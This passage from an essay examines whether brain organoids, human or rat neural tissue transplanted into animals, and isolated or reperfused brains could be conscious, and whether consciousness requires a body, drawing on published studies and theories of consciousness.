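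These systems are the closest anyone has come to the device wired from living neurons. They show that neurons can adapt without the layout of a brain, but not whether experience requires that layout. Linking more chips or using a bigger dish adds neurons, but the cerebellum is a reason not to treat the number of neurons as a measure of progress towards consciousness.

### How organoids grow, and what they lack

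Neural organoids, three-dimensional tissues grown from stem cells, come closer to a brain's organisation. They resemble parts of a developing brain, and their cells largely arrange themselves. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure in *Advances and applications of brain organoids in central nervous system disorders*. Stem cells first clump into a ball. Around day 5, researchers move the ball into a liquid that steers the cells towards becoming nervous tissue. The cells form rosettes that resemble the lining of the neural tube, the structure in an embryo that becomes the brain and spinal cord. Researchers put the tissue into a supporting gel on day 11, then into a shaking or rotating vessel on day 15 to help nutrients reach it. After about two months, the tissue is 2 to 4 millimetres across.

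The lack of a working blood supply limits further growth. Many organoids also lack astrocytes and microglia, which support and protect neurons in a brain. Two organoids from the same procedure can differ considerably. Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, put the typical number of neurons in the tens of millions, and note that even the most advanced organoids have far fewer neurons than an adult mouse brain and are much less complex. They also report that Henry Greely objects to the name "mini-brain" because organoids have no hippocampus, cerebellum or symmetrical cortex with distinct lobes. Of these, the cerebellum is probably the least important for consciousness.

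Scientists can include more of the brain by giving stem cells fewer chemical instructions, so that one organoid develops several kinds of tissue, or by growing different regions separately and fusing them into an "assembloid". In 2025, Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford University joined four organoids in a row to imitate the pathway from sensory neurons through the spinal cord and thalamus to the cortex. When they applied the substance that makes chillies hot to the sensory end, activity spread along the chain. This is a step towards the organisation of a brain, but pain in a person also involves regions that the assembloid didn't contain. A group at Johns Hopkins University also reported a multi-region organoid that year, combining tissue resembling the cerebrum, midbrain and hindbrain with rudimentary blood vessels.

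Some organoids also react to their surroundings. Scientific American describes a type from Paola Arlotta's laboratory at Harvard that grew light-sensitive cells like those of the retina and had neurons that fired in response to light. Arlotta doesn't conclude that these organoids could see. In Madeline Lancaster's laboratory at Cambridge, human organoids connected to a piece of mouse spinal cord and made the attached muscle contract. Other researchers have transplanted organoids into living animals, where they mature further than they do in a dish.

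### Brain waves like those of premature babies

The best-known evidence for brain-like activity comes from Alysson Muotri's laboratory at the University of California, San Diego. In 2019, Cleber Trujillo, Muotri and colleagues reported that their organoids produced coordinated electrical waves resembling those of premature babies. They trained a statistical model to estimate babies' ages from features of their brain recordings. When they applied the model to the organoids, its estimates rose with the organoids' real age. The waves continued for months, until the team ended the experiment.

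This match is at a coarse level of description. The model compared summary features of the recordings, such as the timing between bursts of activity, and very different circuits can share those features. The recordings also differ, because electrodes on a baby's scalp pick up the combined activity of large areas of cortex through the skull, whereas an organoid a few millimetres wide sits directly on its electrodes. Neuroscientists who spoke to Scientific American added that the resemblance could be a coincidence, and that some researchers don't consider a premature baby's brain activity complex enough for consciousness.

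Even if the match were much closer, coordinated waves alone couldn't establish consciousness, because they also occur in deep sleep and seizures. The response to a pulse might be more informative, but researchers developed that test on people who could say at other times what they had experienced. No organoid has given such a report, and it isn't clear that a threshold set on human brains would apply to one.

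### Whether an organoid could be conscious

Wood and colleagues think scientists have been too quick to dismiss the possibility of conscious brain organoids. Their main argument is that these organoids follow the same genetic programme that produces a conscious brain in the womb, so sceptics ought to explain why consciousness alone would fail to appear as the tissue matures. Heart organoids start to beat once they are mature enough. Brain organoids already form networks and produce several of the brain's characteristic rhythms. In some, the pattern of gene activity matches that of a foetal brain up to 24 weeks after conception, around when the thalamus begins to connect with the cortex. Wood and colleagues also call sceptics inconsistent, because researchers justify using organoids by how faithfully they reproduce a developing brain.

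The heart comparison is weaker than it looks, because beating is more like the firing of neurons than like consciousness. Heart muscle cells can beat on their own in a dish, but the heart's function is to pump blood, which takes chambers and valves in the right arrangement. Consciousness may similarly depend on a large-scale arrangement that organoids won't reach by maturing in a dish, without the many signals a growing brain normally gets from the body. A match in gene activity shows that the cells have reached a certain stage, but not that the organoid has a thalamus, let alone one connected to the cortex.

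The argument works better against the claim that organoids will never be conscious. Bioengineers are already working on adding blood vessels, missing cell types and connections between regions, and some of these efforts may succeed. That is a reason to be uncertain about whether future organoids will be conscious, but it isn't evidence that present ones feel anything. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that a mature network might be an "empty house", with the right functions and no experience.

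Theories of consciousness conflict on whether brain organoids could be conscious. Kataoka, Lee and Sawai (2024), in *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications*, cite work by Takuya Niikawa and colleagues to show that even existing organoids could be conscious according to several theories. Integrated information theory is the most likely to be one of them, because some of its supporters set a very low threshold for minimal experience. But Christof Koch, one of its leading proponents, told Scientific American that he doubted any existing organoid could reach the threshold, though a more advanced one might.

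According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely among specialised systems. People have also drawn opposite conclusions about organoids from this theory. Scientific American presents it as ruling out consciousness in organoids, because they have no prefrontal cortex and receive no input. Wood and colleagues think organoids' spontaneous activity already contains the beginnings of such a broadcast. A sceptic can reply that widespread firing is a broadcast only if it carries information that other systems use, and such information is hard to identify in an organoid with no senses and no task. Seth described the underlying problem to Scientific American as a circularity, since our confidence that an organoid is conscious depends on which theory we already believe.

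In *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness* (2024), James Croxford and Tim Bayne try to avoid choosing a theory of consciousness. They propose two constraints on any adequate theory, that consciousness depends on embodiment and that it depends on representation. An organoid with no sensory input or motor output seems to have no body to regulate and nothing for its states to represent, so they conclude that it isn't a plausible candidate for consciousness. Their argument covers only disembodied organoids, and they accept that other kinds may call for caution. Anyone who thinks a brain could have experiences without a body, or that experience need not represent anything, will reject at least one of the constraints.

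Owen has a different reason for doubt. He told Undark that if consciousness is a capacity that a subject exercises by using a brain, then an organoid can be conscious only if it is a subject, and it may be merely a part, like a piece of someone's brain on a dish. He still thinks organoids are more likely to be conscious than AI systems, because they have more in common with human brains. But it is hard to say what makes something a subject without assuming the answer. Requiring a whole organism rules out organoids by definition, while requiring only a capacity for experience leaves us asking again whether organoids can be conscious.

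At present, the sceptics have the better case about a typical organoid. It lacks most of the large-scale organisation that seems to matter in human brains, and the evidence that it is conscious consists of partial resemblances to them. The sceptics' case weakens with each region or sense organ that researchers add.

### Precautions

Kataoka and colleagues list Jonathan Birch, Heather Browning and Niikawa's group among those who have proposed protecting organoids before anyone can show that they are conscious. Niikawa and colleagues suggest that where there is real doubt, researchers should treat an organoid as conscious and ask what kinds of experience it could have. If it could have only sensations that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant, it is unclear whether anything could be bad for it. If it could feel pain, Kataoka and colleagues think the principles that govern research on laboratory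 animals should apply.

A precautionary rule also needs a trigger, or it would cover every dish of neurons. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch proposes treating an organoid as a serious candidate for sentience if it has a working brainstem, or an artificial equivalent, that regulates arousal and produces cycles of sleep and waking. A purely cortical organoid wouldn't meet this condition however large it grew. The proposal fits Hermida's view that feeling begins in the brainstem, but people who locate consciousness in the cortex may think it picks out the wrong organoids.

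Researchers at Yale University took precautions of this kind with whole pig brains they had partly revived hours after the animals died. Scientific American reports that they used drugs to block brain-wide activity and stopped work when they saw what looked like a coordinated signal in one brain. A specialist judged that the signal wasn't consistent with consciousness, but the researchers anaesthetised the brains anyway. But Lancaster warned that stopping organoid research over a philosophical thought experiment would harm patients whose neurological disorders have no treatment.

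The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, doesn't require special ethical review for organoids grown in a dish. Its stated reason, in the 2021 guidelines quoted by Wood and colleagues, is that there is "no biological evidence" of concerns such as consciousness or pain. In 2025 the society revised its guidelines on embryo models grown from stem cells.

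## Grown neural tissue inside living animals and people

An organoid in a dish lacks a blood supply, sense organs and anything to control, and a living brain can provide all three. Shen and Kokaia (2025), in *Brain Organoid Transplantation*, reviewed 24 studies of human brain organoids transplanted into the brains of living animals. The tissue generally survived, matured and connected with its host. The hosts were presumably conscious already, so it is hard to tell what, if anything, the grown tissue adds to their experience.

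### Human tissue in a rat's brain

One of the most detailed experiments comes from Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford, which later built the chain of four organoids. In *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids*, Revah, Gore and colleagues (2022) injected human cortical organoids into the brains of rats three to seven days old, in the part of the cortex that handles touch, including touch from the whiskers. They chose newborns because fibres from the thalamus are still growing into the cortex at that age and might grow into the human tissue too. The rats had a defective immune system, so they didn't reject the human cells.

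About two months later, scans detected the human tissue in 81% of 72 animals. The tissue grew ninefold in volume over three months, and rat blood vessels and microglia spread through it. The human neurons grew much larger than neurons from the same batch that stayed in a dish, and the total length of their branches was about six times as great. After a year, 74% of the rats were still alive, and the team found no problems with their movement or memory.

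To test whether touch signals reached the human cells, the researchers used cells with an added gene that made them fire in response to blue light, so they could be told apart from rat cells. When the researchers moved the rats' whiskers, 54% of the identified human cells fired more. The response was slow, peaking after about 650 milliseconds, whereas neurons in a rat's own touch cortex usually respond within a few tens of milliseconds. The rats were under anaesthesia, so signals from the whiskers can evidently reach the human tissue when the rat probably feels nothing.

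In the behavioural test, the team implanted an optical fibre and shone blue or red light into the tissue for five seconds at a time. A thirsty rat got water if it licked during the blue light but not during the red. On the first day, the colour made no difference to how much the rats licked. By day 15, eight of the nine rats with light-sensitive human cells licked more during the blue light. None of the nine control rats did, because their human cells didn't respond to light.

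The rats already wanted water, and they learned to treat activity in the human tissue as a sign that it was available. They may have felt something when the light came on, since people often report tingling when surgeons stimulate the touch area of their cortex. But Revah and colleagues found signs of activity in several of the rats' own brain regions after the stimulation, including the prefrontal cortex and part of the thalamus. If the rats had a sensation, these regions could have produced it after the human cells passed on a signal.

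Two other experiments leave the same question open, because the grafts were clearly active in both but so was the rest of the brain. *Multimodal monitoring of human cortical organoids implanted in mice reveal functional connection* reports that organoids in adult mice had responses to visual stimuli that matched those of the surrounding cortex. *Human cerebral organoids establish subcortical projections in the mouse brain after transplantation* reports that mice with human organoids startled more strongly at a sound they had learned to fear.

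There is also some reason to doubt that the tissue in the rats could support experience by itself. It contained neurons typical of different cortical layers, but they weren't arranged in layers, and it lacked the inhibitory neurons that normally restrain activity. Most of the recorded cells fired together in bursts of about half a second, separated by about two seconds of silence, and their activity was more tightly correlated than in rats without grafts. Revah and colleagues don't know whether this is a normal stage of development or a result of the missing cells. Either way, the activity looks more like deep sleep than wakefulness.

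### Rat neurons in mice

In 2024, two teams published experiments in which rat cells joined a mouse's brain from the start of its development. Both used a method called blastocyst complementation. Researchers alter a mouse embryo's genes so that a certain type of cell or tissue will be missing or won't work. When the embryo is a blastocyst, a hollow ball of cells a few days old, they inject rat stem cells into it and transfer it to a surrogate mother. As the embryo grows, the rat cells can replace the missing or faulty cells or tissue.

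Throesch, bin Imtiaz and colleagues (2024), in *Functional sensory circuits built from neurons of two species*, tested whether rat neurons could restore the sense of smell in mice. In some mice, a toxin gene killed the neurons that detect odours. In others, a different toxin left these neurons alive but stopped them from passing on signals. The researchers then timed how long each mouse took to find a buried cookie. Rat neurons helped the mice whose own smell neurons were dead, though less than neurons from other mice did. They didn't help the mice whose own neurons were silenced, perhaps because the silenced cells competed with them for connections.

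Kristin Baldwin, who led the work, said in Scientific American's *Rat Neurons Repair Mouse Brains That Lack a Sense of Smell* that the mice "perceived the world through the other species' nose". The phrase is apt because the neurons that detect odours are in the lining of the nose. Replacing them is more like giving someone new eyes than replacing the part of the brain that processes vision. Rat cells also spread through the mice's brains, but in different places and amounts in each animal.

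The other team replaced much more of the brain. CEBSIT's *Generation of Rat Forebrain Tissues in Mice* (2024), an account from a Chinese research centre involved in the work, reports that the researchers disabled the gene *Hesx1* in fertilised mouse eggs. Without this gene, a mouse doesn't form a forebrain, the region that includes the cortex and the hippocampus, and it dies soon after birth. In embryos that received rat stem cells, those cells formed forebrain tissue. The tissue developed at the pace of a mouse forebrain and grew to the same size, although rat brains normally develop more slowly and become larger.

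Rat neurons in these animals sent fibres to the thalamus and brainstem and formed working connections with mouse neurons. The researchers tested whether the animals could learn the position of a hidden platform in a pool of water, how they explored an open space and whether they remembered a place where they had been frightened. They found no significant differences from mice whose forebrains came entirely from mouse cells. Earlier experiments with donor cells from other mice had also restored the cortex and hippocampus, and those animals learned and remembered normally.

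Most of the animals had a mixture of rat and mouse cells in the forebrain, so "rat forebrain" is an overstatement. Pluchino and Lombardi (2024), in *Crossing species boundaries in regenerative neuroscience with rat–mouse brain chimeras*, report that only 16 of 417 animals had a forebrain made completely from rat cells. On average, the rat cells' share of the forebrain fell from nearly 100% to about 60% as the embryos developed, possibly because mouse cells outcompeted them. The 16 complete cases matter most because an animal with a mixed forebrain could rely partly on its mouse neurons to do well in the water maze.

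It is also unclear how many of the animals survived. CEBSIT says that all the animals with rebuilt forebrains reached adulthood. But Pluchino and Lombardi say that in one part of the same project, the team injected 956 embryos and got eight chimeras (animals with cells from both species). Only two of the eight lived beyond 14 days. CEBSIT may have been describing only the animals in its main comparison. In the smell experiments, 3,651 embryos injected with the main line of rat cells produced 256 chimeras, or 7%.

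### Dopamine neurons in people with Parkinson's disease

Unlike rats and mice, human patients can say what they experience. In Parkinson's disease, dopamine-producing neurons in the midbrain gradually die. These neurons normally supply dopamine to the putamen, a structure deep in the brain that helps control movement, and without them people become slow, stiff and shaky. In 2025, two teams published the results of small trials in which surgeons injected immature dopamine neurons, grown from stem cells, into the putamen on both sides of the brain.

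A team at Kyoto University treated seven patients with cells made from reprogrammed adult cells and followed them for two years. In the six patients whose symptoms the team assessed, scans showed that dopamine production in the putamen had risen by about 45% on average. Four of the six moved better when off their usual medication. The average improvement was 9.5 points on a scale that runs to 132.

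The other trial, in the United States and Canada, used embryonic stem cells and enrolled 12 patients. Five got a low dose and seven got a high one. After 18 months, scans again indicated that the cells had survived, and patients in the high-dose group had improved by an average of 23 points on the same scale. Neither team reported the uncontrolled movements that some patients had developed after earlier transplants of foetal tissue.

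The scans are good evidence that the grafts survived and made dopamine, but the evidence about symptoms is weaker. Neither trial had a control group, and people with Parkinson's disease often improve when they expect a treatment to work. Transplants of foetal tissue also looked promising in the 1990s, until trials comparing them with sham surgery gave disappointing results.

The grafts don't restore the original anatomy, because surgeons put the new cells directly into the putamen, whereas the lost neurons had their cell bodies in the midbrain and sent long fibres to the putamen. Releasing dopamine in the right place seems to be enough for at least part of the benefit, and drugs that the brain turns into dopamine also help. This role therefore depends less on exact wiring than many others do, so success here is weak evidence that grown tissue could do what the cortex does. There is also only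 about one grafted cell for every ten thousand neurons in the brain. The patients were conscious before the operation and would have remained conscious if every grafted cell had died.

### What the rest of the brain may be doing

In all these experiments, grown neurons received and sent signals inside animals or people that were presumably conscious, and in most cases they changed what the host did. These results don't show that the grown tissue is itself conscious or part of the physical basis of the host's experience, because a part of the brain can be alive, connected and useful without being either, as the cerebellum seems to be.

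A more informative result would be a host whose consciousness depended on tissue that was wholly or mostly grown. Researchers would need good evidence that the host was conscious and that its remaining original tissue couldn't make it so. Showing that the host lost consciousness when the grown tissue was switched off wouldn't establish the second point, because the grown tissue might only enable the original tissue to produce consciousness. For example, grown tissue in the upper brainstem might only keep the original cortex awake. The more of the original brain researchers replaced, the less original tissue would remain that could be producing the experience.

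By this standard, the mice with a complete rat forebrain are the closest case so far. Mice without a forebrain die soon after birth, but these mice learned and remembered, assuming that those with a complete rat forebrain did as well as the group as a whole. If experience requires a cortex, and a mouse that behaves like this is conscious, then the experience of these mice depends on rat neurons. This doesn't follow if basic feeling comes from the brainstem, as Hermida holds, because mouse cells could still have built most of it.

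Even on the cortical view, the result is less surprising than it sounds, because ordinary mice and rats both have a cortex, and if both are conscious, it would be strange if a mouse with a rat's cortex were not. The experiment counts against the idea that a conscious brain and its body have to come from the same embryo, or even the same species, but few people believed that. The rat cells also grew in a womb, inside an embryo that gave them the usual signals in the usual order, so the rat forebrain is much more like an ordinary brain than like one grown in a laboratory. The organoids in Revah's rats spent their first month or two in a dish, but those rats had almost all of their own brains and didn't need the human tissue. An experiment that combined the two approaches would replace a missing forebrain with tissue that had done much of its growing in a laboratory.

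### Plans to replace the neocortex

The neocortex is the layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex. Jean Hébert, a neuroscientist who studies ageing, has proposed replacing it a small piece at a time with young, laboratory-grown tissue. He hopes that functions and memories will spread into each new piece if surgeons wait long enough before removing the next old one. Philosophers have long used gradual replacement with artificial parts in arguments about consciousness, but Hébert's replacements would be living neurons, and his aim is medical. He now manages FRONT, a programme at ARPA-H, a United States government agency that funds ambitious health research. FRONT has the more modest goal of repairing neocortex damaged by strokes, injuries and disease.

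Hébert points out that people with slow-growing brain tumours can often still speak after the tumour has destroyed an area they used for language, because other areas take over. This is good evidence that functions can move between brain areas. But the tissue that takes over has been part of the same brain for decades, and keeping the ability to speak doesn't show that memories would also survive.

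The published results fall far short of the plan. Shen and Kokaia describe an animal experiment in which three organoids of about 70,000 cells each filled the cavity left by a stroke. Filling a cavity is much easier than restoring the lost tissue's function. In another experiment, six-week-old organoids sent out more fibres than ten-week-old ones but sometimes overgrew, which would be dangerous inside a skull. The missing layers in Revah's rats are also a serious problem, because the neocortex's normal connections follow its layers.

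If these problems can be solved, we could learn something long before anyone has a completely new neocortex. A stroke that destroys the primary visual cortex on one side leaves a person blind in half of their field of view. Some of these patients can still point to objects there while insisting they see nothing, an ability called blindsight. Suppose surgeons replaced the lost area with grown tissue and a patient began to report seeing things in the blind half, not just to point more accurately. The grown tissue would then be doing something for conscious vision that the rest of the brain couldn't do without it. But it might only be passing signals on, as the eyes do. To rule that out, surgeons would also have to replace the areas that receive those signals.

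## Whether a brain needs a body to be conscious

Every host in the transplant experiments already had a body, so those experiments can't show what a body contributes. In the thought experiment, scientists grow the brain first and give it a body afterwards. It might become conscious at that moment, or it might have been conscious already. Which is more likely depends on what it means to say that a brain needs a body, and there are at least four different claims here:

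- A brain needs a body to stay alive. Something has to deliver oxygen and sugar to the neurons and carry away their waste. If a machine can do this, the grown brain could be conscious before anyone implants it.
- A brain needs a body to develop normally. Implantation might then come too late for a brain that had finished growing without one.
- A brain needs a body to have experiences like ours. A brain in a tank might feel something, but nothing like hunger or a handshake. Implantation would change what it experienced.
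- A body is part of what consciousness consists in. No brain would then be conscious by itself, however well it worked.

If a brain is already mature, active and well supplied with blood, only the last of these claims implies that its consciousness depends on being implanted in a body. The claim about content would also imply this if every experience had to include some bodily feeling, such as warmth or effort, but that premise needs a separate argument.

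### What it would take to keep a brain in a vat

In a well-known thought experiment, surgeons remove someone's brain, keep it alive in a vat of nutrients and wire its nerve endings to a computer that sends exactly the signals the body used to send. Philosophers have mostly used this story to ask how anyone can know they aren't such a brain, and they usually assume that its experiences would continue unchanged. Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, argue that this assumption seems safe only because nobody specifies how the vat would work.

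They start with the blood supply. When neurons in one part of the brain become more active, nearby vessels deliver more blood there, so the vat's plumbing would have to respond to the brain from moment to moment. The brain also helps to set its own sugar supply by triggering the release of hormones that raise blood glucose. Pumping in nutrients at a fixed rate would soon damage the brain, so the vat and the brain would have to regulate each other.

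Imitating the senses would also be difficult. For sight, the computer would have to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve and change the pattern each time the brain tried to move its missing eyes. Cosmelli and Thompson doubt that a computer could do this for all the senses without real sense organs and muscles. They conclude that an adequate vat would be "a surrogate body" that maintained itself and interacted with its surroundings.

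As a claim about engineering, this is plausible. *Evaluating the translational value of postmortem brain reperfusion technology* compares the machine that Yale researchers used on dead pigs' brains to an oxygenation device combined with a dialysis machine, so it stands in for the lungs and kidneys as well as the heart. *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury* describes experiments in which researchers added a liver to such a circuit. But the brain may not have to control these functions itself. In *Maintenance of pig brain function under extracorporeal pulsatile circulatory control (EPCC)*, Shariff, Dobariya and colleagues (2023) reported that pigs' brains kept working while a machine outside the body controlled their circulation.

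Cosmelli and Thompson also think that if the brain processes that matter for consciousness can't occur without a body, we have reason to believe the body partly constitutes consciousness and doesn't merely enable it. This doesn't follow, because an enabling condition can be indispensable too. People stay conscious for several seconds after blood stops reaching the brain, which suggests that blood flow sustains the relevant activity but isn't part of it.

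Their better argument is that neurons and the rest of the body affect each other so much that no experiment could switch experience off by changing the neurons alone. Any change in firing also changes blood flow, chemistry and hormones, so we may be unable to single out a purely neural process as the basis of experience. However, these changes happen at different speeds. What someone sees can change in a fraction of a second, while many hormones take minutes to act, so we can at least ask which changes keep pace with experience.

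### Theories that give the body a larger role

According to sensorimotor theories, such as the one Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë proposed in 2001, seeing is a way of exploring the world. Seeing a plate as round is partly knowing how its appearance would change if you moved your head. Some of the best evidence comes from devices that Paul Bach-y-Rita began building in the 1960s, which turned a camera's picture into vibrations on a blind person's skin. Users came to perceive objects in front of them when they steered the camera themselves, but felt only patterns on their skin when it moved without their control.

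This supports the claim that movement shapes the content of experience, but it doesn't show that experience needs movement, since the people who weren't steering still felt the vibrations. A sensorimotor theorist also has to say where the knowledge of how things would look is stored. If it is stored in the brain, a brain that had learned it could presumably use it without a body, and the theory would support only the claim about development.

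Seth gives the body a more basic role. On his account, the brain constantly predicts the causes of its sensory signals, and our experience is the content of its best predictions. For signals from inside the body, the brain's main task is to keep the heart and blood within limits the body can survive, rather than to find out about them. Seth thinks that emotions, and the basic feeling of being a living body, come from these predictions, and that the rest of experience is built on them. This is part of his wider case that consciousness depends on life.

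His theory is close to the views of Damasio and Panksepp. Cosmelli and Thompson also rely on those views, and add an estimate that the brain needs at most 1% of its energy budget to deal with demands from the outside world. They infer that its most important task is to keep its own activity within workable limits, in step with the body. But a brain could spend most of its energy on internal activity that has little to do with the body, such as maintaining memories.

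Seth's account also leaves unclear whether consciousness requires an actual body or only a brain that predicts one. After an amputation, many people still feel the missing limb, sometimes painfully. If a brain can go on predicting an arm that isn't there, perhaps a brain in a vat could do the same for a whole body, and feel hungry without a stomach. To make the body constitutive, Seth's supporters would have to add that the brain must actually regulate something, not just generate the predictions that normally guide regulation.

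### Consciousness without movement or sensation

Some conditions cut people off from their surroundings without making them unconscious. *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (Bayne, Seth and Massimini, 2020) reviews many of them. In locked-in syndrome, damage to the brainstem blocks almost all movement. Most patients can still blink and move their eyes up and down, and some have dictated books this way. A few lose even these movements, but there is no reason to think that they then stop being conscious.

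The sleeping brain also suppresses most signals from the senses and stops most muscles from moving, yet a dreamer can experience running through a brightly lit street. People who go blind can still see in their dreams. The anaesthetic ketamine can block signals from the outside world and the body well enough for surgeons to operate, while the patient has vivid and sometimes terrifying experiences.

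The most extreme natural cases may be severe cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. Some patients become completely paralysed and lose so much sensation that doctors could mistake them for brain-dead. Their brain waves can still look like those of someone awake. Some who recovered told doctors they had been vividly conscious while paralysed.

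These cases are strong evidence against the view that consciousness requires movement, or a rich exchange with the outside world, at the time of the experience. Dreams are still experiences even if, as sensorimotor theorists can point out, they are often unstable and short on detail. The cases are much weaker evidence against Seth's theory, because all these people had a beating heart and a brain that kept regulating a living body. Even when nerves fail, hormones and other chemicals in the blood still carry information to the brain. All of these people had also used their senses and muscles for years.

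### Dennett's remote body

The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a more radical separation in his story "Where Am I?" (1978). The narrator, also called Dennett, agrees to retrieve a buried warhead whose radiation harms brains but not other tissue. Surgeons first move his brain to a vat and connect it by radio to the nerves of his body. When he looks at the vat, he tries to think of himself as being inside it but can't. He seems to be standing outside, looking at his own brain.

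Dennett was asking where a person is, but his story also bears on whether a remote body would be enough for consciousness. Distance alone shouldn't end experience if the brain and body still exchange the same signals at nearly the same times. A radio signal covers the roughly 700 kilometres from Houston to Tulsa in less than 3 milliseconds, whereas the signal from a touch on the foot takes tens of milliseconds to reach the brain along nerves.

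The story also splits the jobs of a normal body between two objects. The remote body provides sight, touch and movement, while the vat keeps the brain alive. A sensorimotor theorist should regard the remote body as the important one. If experience instead rests on regulating a living system, the vat matters at least as much, and how much experience the brain has may depend on how closely the brain and the vat regulate each other.

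In the story, the radio links fail while the body is underground, and the narrator finds himself in Houston, still thinking but unable to see, hear or feel anything. Dennett invented this outcome, so the fact that most readers accept it easily isn't evidence that it would happen. Cosmelli and Thompson quote his warning that such stories, which he calls intuition pumps, are "not arguments". The real cases of paralysis and lost sensation are better evidence that a brain could stay conscious for a while after losing its connection to a remote body.

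The body could also be artificial. Engineers have already connected neurons on a chip to a robot dog, but the neurons and the dog don't maintain each other, as Cosmelli and Thompson require of a brain and its surrogate body. They describe this requirement in terms of what the system does, so a machine that regulated its own supply of energy and materials might qualify. People who think the body must consist of living cells would reject such a machine, but they need a reason beyond the importance of regulation.

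### Looking for islands of awareness

Bayne, Seth and Massimini use the term "island of awareness" for a stream of consciousness that isn't shaped by sensory input, including signals from the body, and can't be expressed through movement. A locked-in patient who can still hear isn't an island, and dreamers aren't either, because they can wake up. Bayne and colleagues consider three candidates: whole brains outside the skull, brain organoids, and cortex that surgeons have disconnected from the rest of the brain.

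Surgeons produce this isolated cortex through an operation called hemispherotomy, which treats severe epilepsy, mostly in children. They cut the connections between the damaged hemisphere and the brainstem, thalamus and healthy hemisphere, but leave the damaged hemisphere in the skull with its blood supply. The healthy hemisphere continues to support an ordinary conscious life, but nobody can find out whether the isolated one is conscious by asking it questions.

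In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (2025), Colombo, Favaro and colleagues compared recordings from ten awake children before and after surgery. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large area at the side and back of one hemisphere in the other three. In recordings made 7 to 35 months after the operation, the isolated cortex produced large waves slower than two cycles a second, like those of deep sleep, while the healthy side remained in a waking pattern.

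The researchers also measured how the signal's power, *P*, varied with its frequency, *f*. In brain recordings, power falls roughly as *P*(*f*) ∝ *f*<sup>β</sup>, where β is a negative number called the spectral exponent. A more negative β means that slow activity dominates, as it does in deep sleep, under general anaesthesia and in the vegetative state. After surgery, β became more negative in the isolated cortex of all ten children. Compared with recordings from 44 healthy children, the values fell between those of the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep. People can still dream in these stages, but often report no experience when woken.

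Colombo and colleagues conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is probably absent or reduced. They are right to leave room for doubt, because people woken from the deepest stage of sleep report no experience only about 70% of the time, and children with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, are conscious despite prominent slow waves. Scalp electrodes can also miss a small area with different activity. Activity in the damaged hemispheres already resembled slight drowsiness before the operation, although the change afterwards was much larger.

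Brain scans are less discouraging. In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) studied 26 people who had had the operation. Eight had enough undamaged tissue for the researchers to analyse the isolated side. In these hemispheres, activity still rose and fell together across the default-mode network, a group of regions that become more active when people daydream or remember. However, it no longer moved in the opposite direction to activity elsewhere, as it usually does. Bauer and colleagues take this as a sign that any consciousness in the isolated hemisphere may be reduced. In *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) had drawn a similar conclusion from earlier scans.

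Bauer and colleagues regard the default-mode network as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Colombo and colleagues point out that psychedelic drugs can disrupt the network during vivid experiences, which makes it doubtful that the network is even necessary. The network can also persist under anaesthesia and in deep sleep, so an isolated hemisphere could have both an intact network and the slow waves seen in unconsciousness. The waves are the better evidence of whether it is conscious.

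Even if the isolated cortex feels nothing, that doesn't show that a brain needs a body. The operation cuts this cortex off from both the body and much of the rest of the brain, so we couldn't tell which loss mattered. The slow waves probably come from losing input from the brainstem and thalamus, which are parts of the brain, because the healthy hemisphere also lost its connections to the other side and its activity didn't slow significantly.

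Bayne and colleagues suggest that researchers could next try replacing the missing input with electrical or chemical stimulation. They compare the brainstem's contribution to lightning that starts a forest fire, which a cigarette could also have started. If stimulation restored complex, wakeful activity in isolated cortex, that would be some evidence that the lower regions only enable consciousness. But those regions might instead be part of its basis, in which case only a whole brain could be an island of awareness.

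### The pig brains

The Yale experiment used whole brains, so it avoids the problem of the missing brainstem and thalamus. *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem* (Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues, 2019) describes work on the brains of pigs that had died four hours earlier. According to ScienceAlert, the team got 32 brains from a food processing facility, so it didn't kill any animals for the research. The team connected the brains' arteries to a system called BrainEx, which pumped in an oxygen-carrying fluid in pulses for six hours.

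Fewer cells died than in untreated brains. Blood vessels could widen again, support cells responded to signs of injury, and the tissue used oxygen and sugar. Some neurons also passed signals to one another, though *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* notes that this was found in a small number of neurons that the team had tested outside the brain. There was no coordinated electrical activity across the whole brain, so there was no sign of consciousness.

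The absence of such activity is little evidence about whether a brain needs a body, because the team had added a drug to the fluid to suppress it. The researchers were also ready to use anaesthetics and cooling if it appeared anyway (Medical Xpress, 2019). The four hours without oxygen might also have done too much damage for it to return. Bayne and colleagues describe much earlier experiments on isolated guinea pig brains, in which researchers kept the brains cool but used no such drug. Electrical signals still travelled through chains of several connections in those brains, but that isn't the activity of an awake brain either.

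If researchers repeated the pig experiment without the drug and saw the complex responses typical of consciousness, it would be hard to maintain that a brain needs a body while it is having an experience. Cosmelli and Thompson could reply that the machine had become the brain's body, but the machine had no senses or limbs, and its operators controlled much of it. The result still wouldn't show that a brain can be conscious without ever having had a body, because each pig's brain had developed inside a living animal.

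### A brain that never had a body

Testing whether consciousness requires a history of embodiment would take a brain that had never been in a body, and organoids are the closest thing available. Bayne and colleagues point out that organoids have no history of interaction with the world, but also haven't suffered the violent disruption that an isolated hemisphere or a dead pig's brain has. However, if an organoid weren't conscious, that could easily be due to the many other things it lacks besides a body.

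A full-sized brain would be far more informative, but it might not develop properly without a body. Cosmelli and Thompson describe evidence that small muscle twitches during sleep, which resemble the movements of a human foetus, help organise spinal reflexes and the area of the cortex that maps the body. A brain without muscles would not get this feedback. However, some people born without an arm or a leg have felt a phantom limb in its place. This suggests that the brain can develop a map of a limb without signals from it, although these people had the rest of a body and could see other people's limbs.

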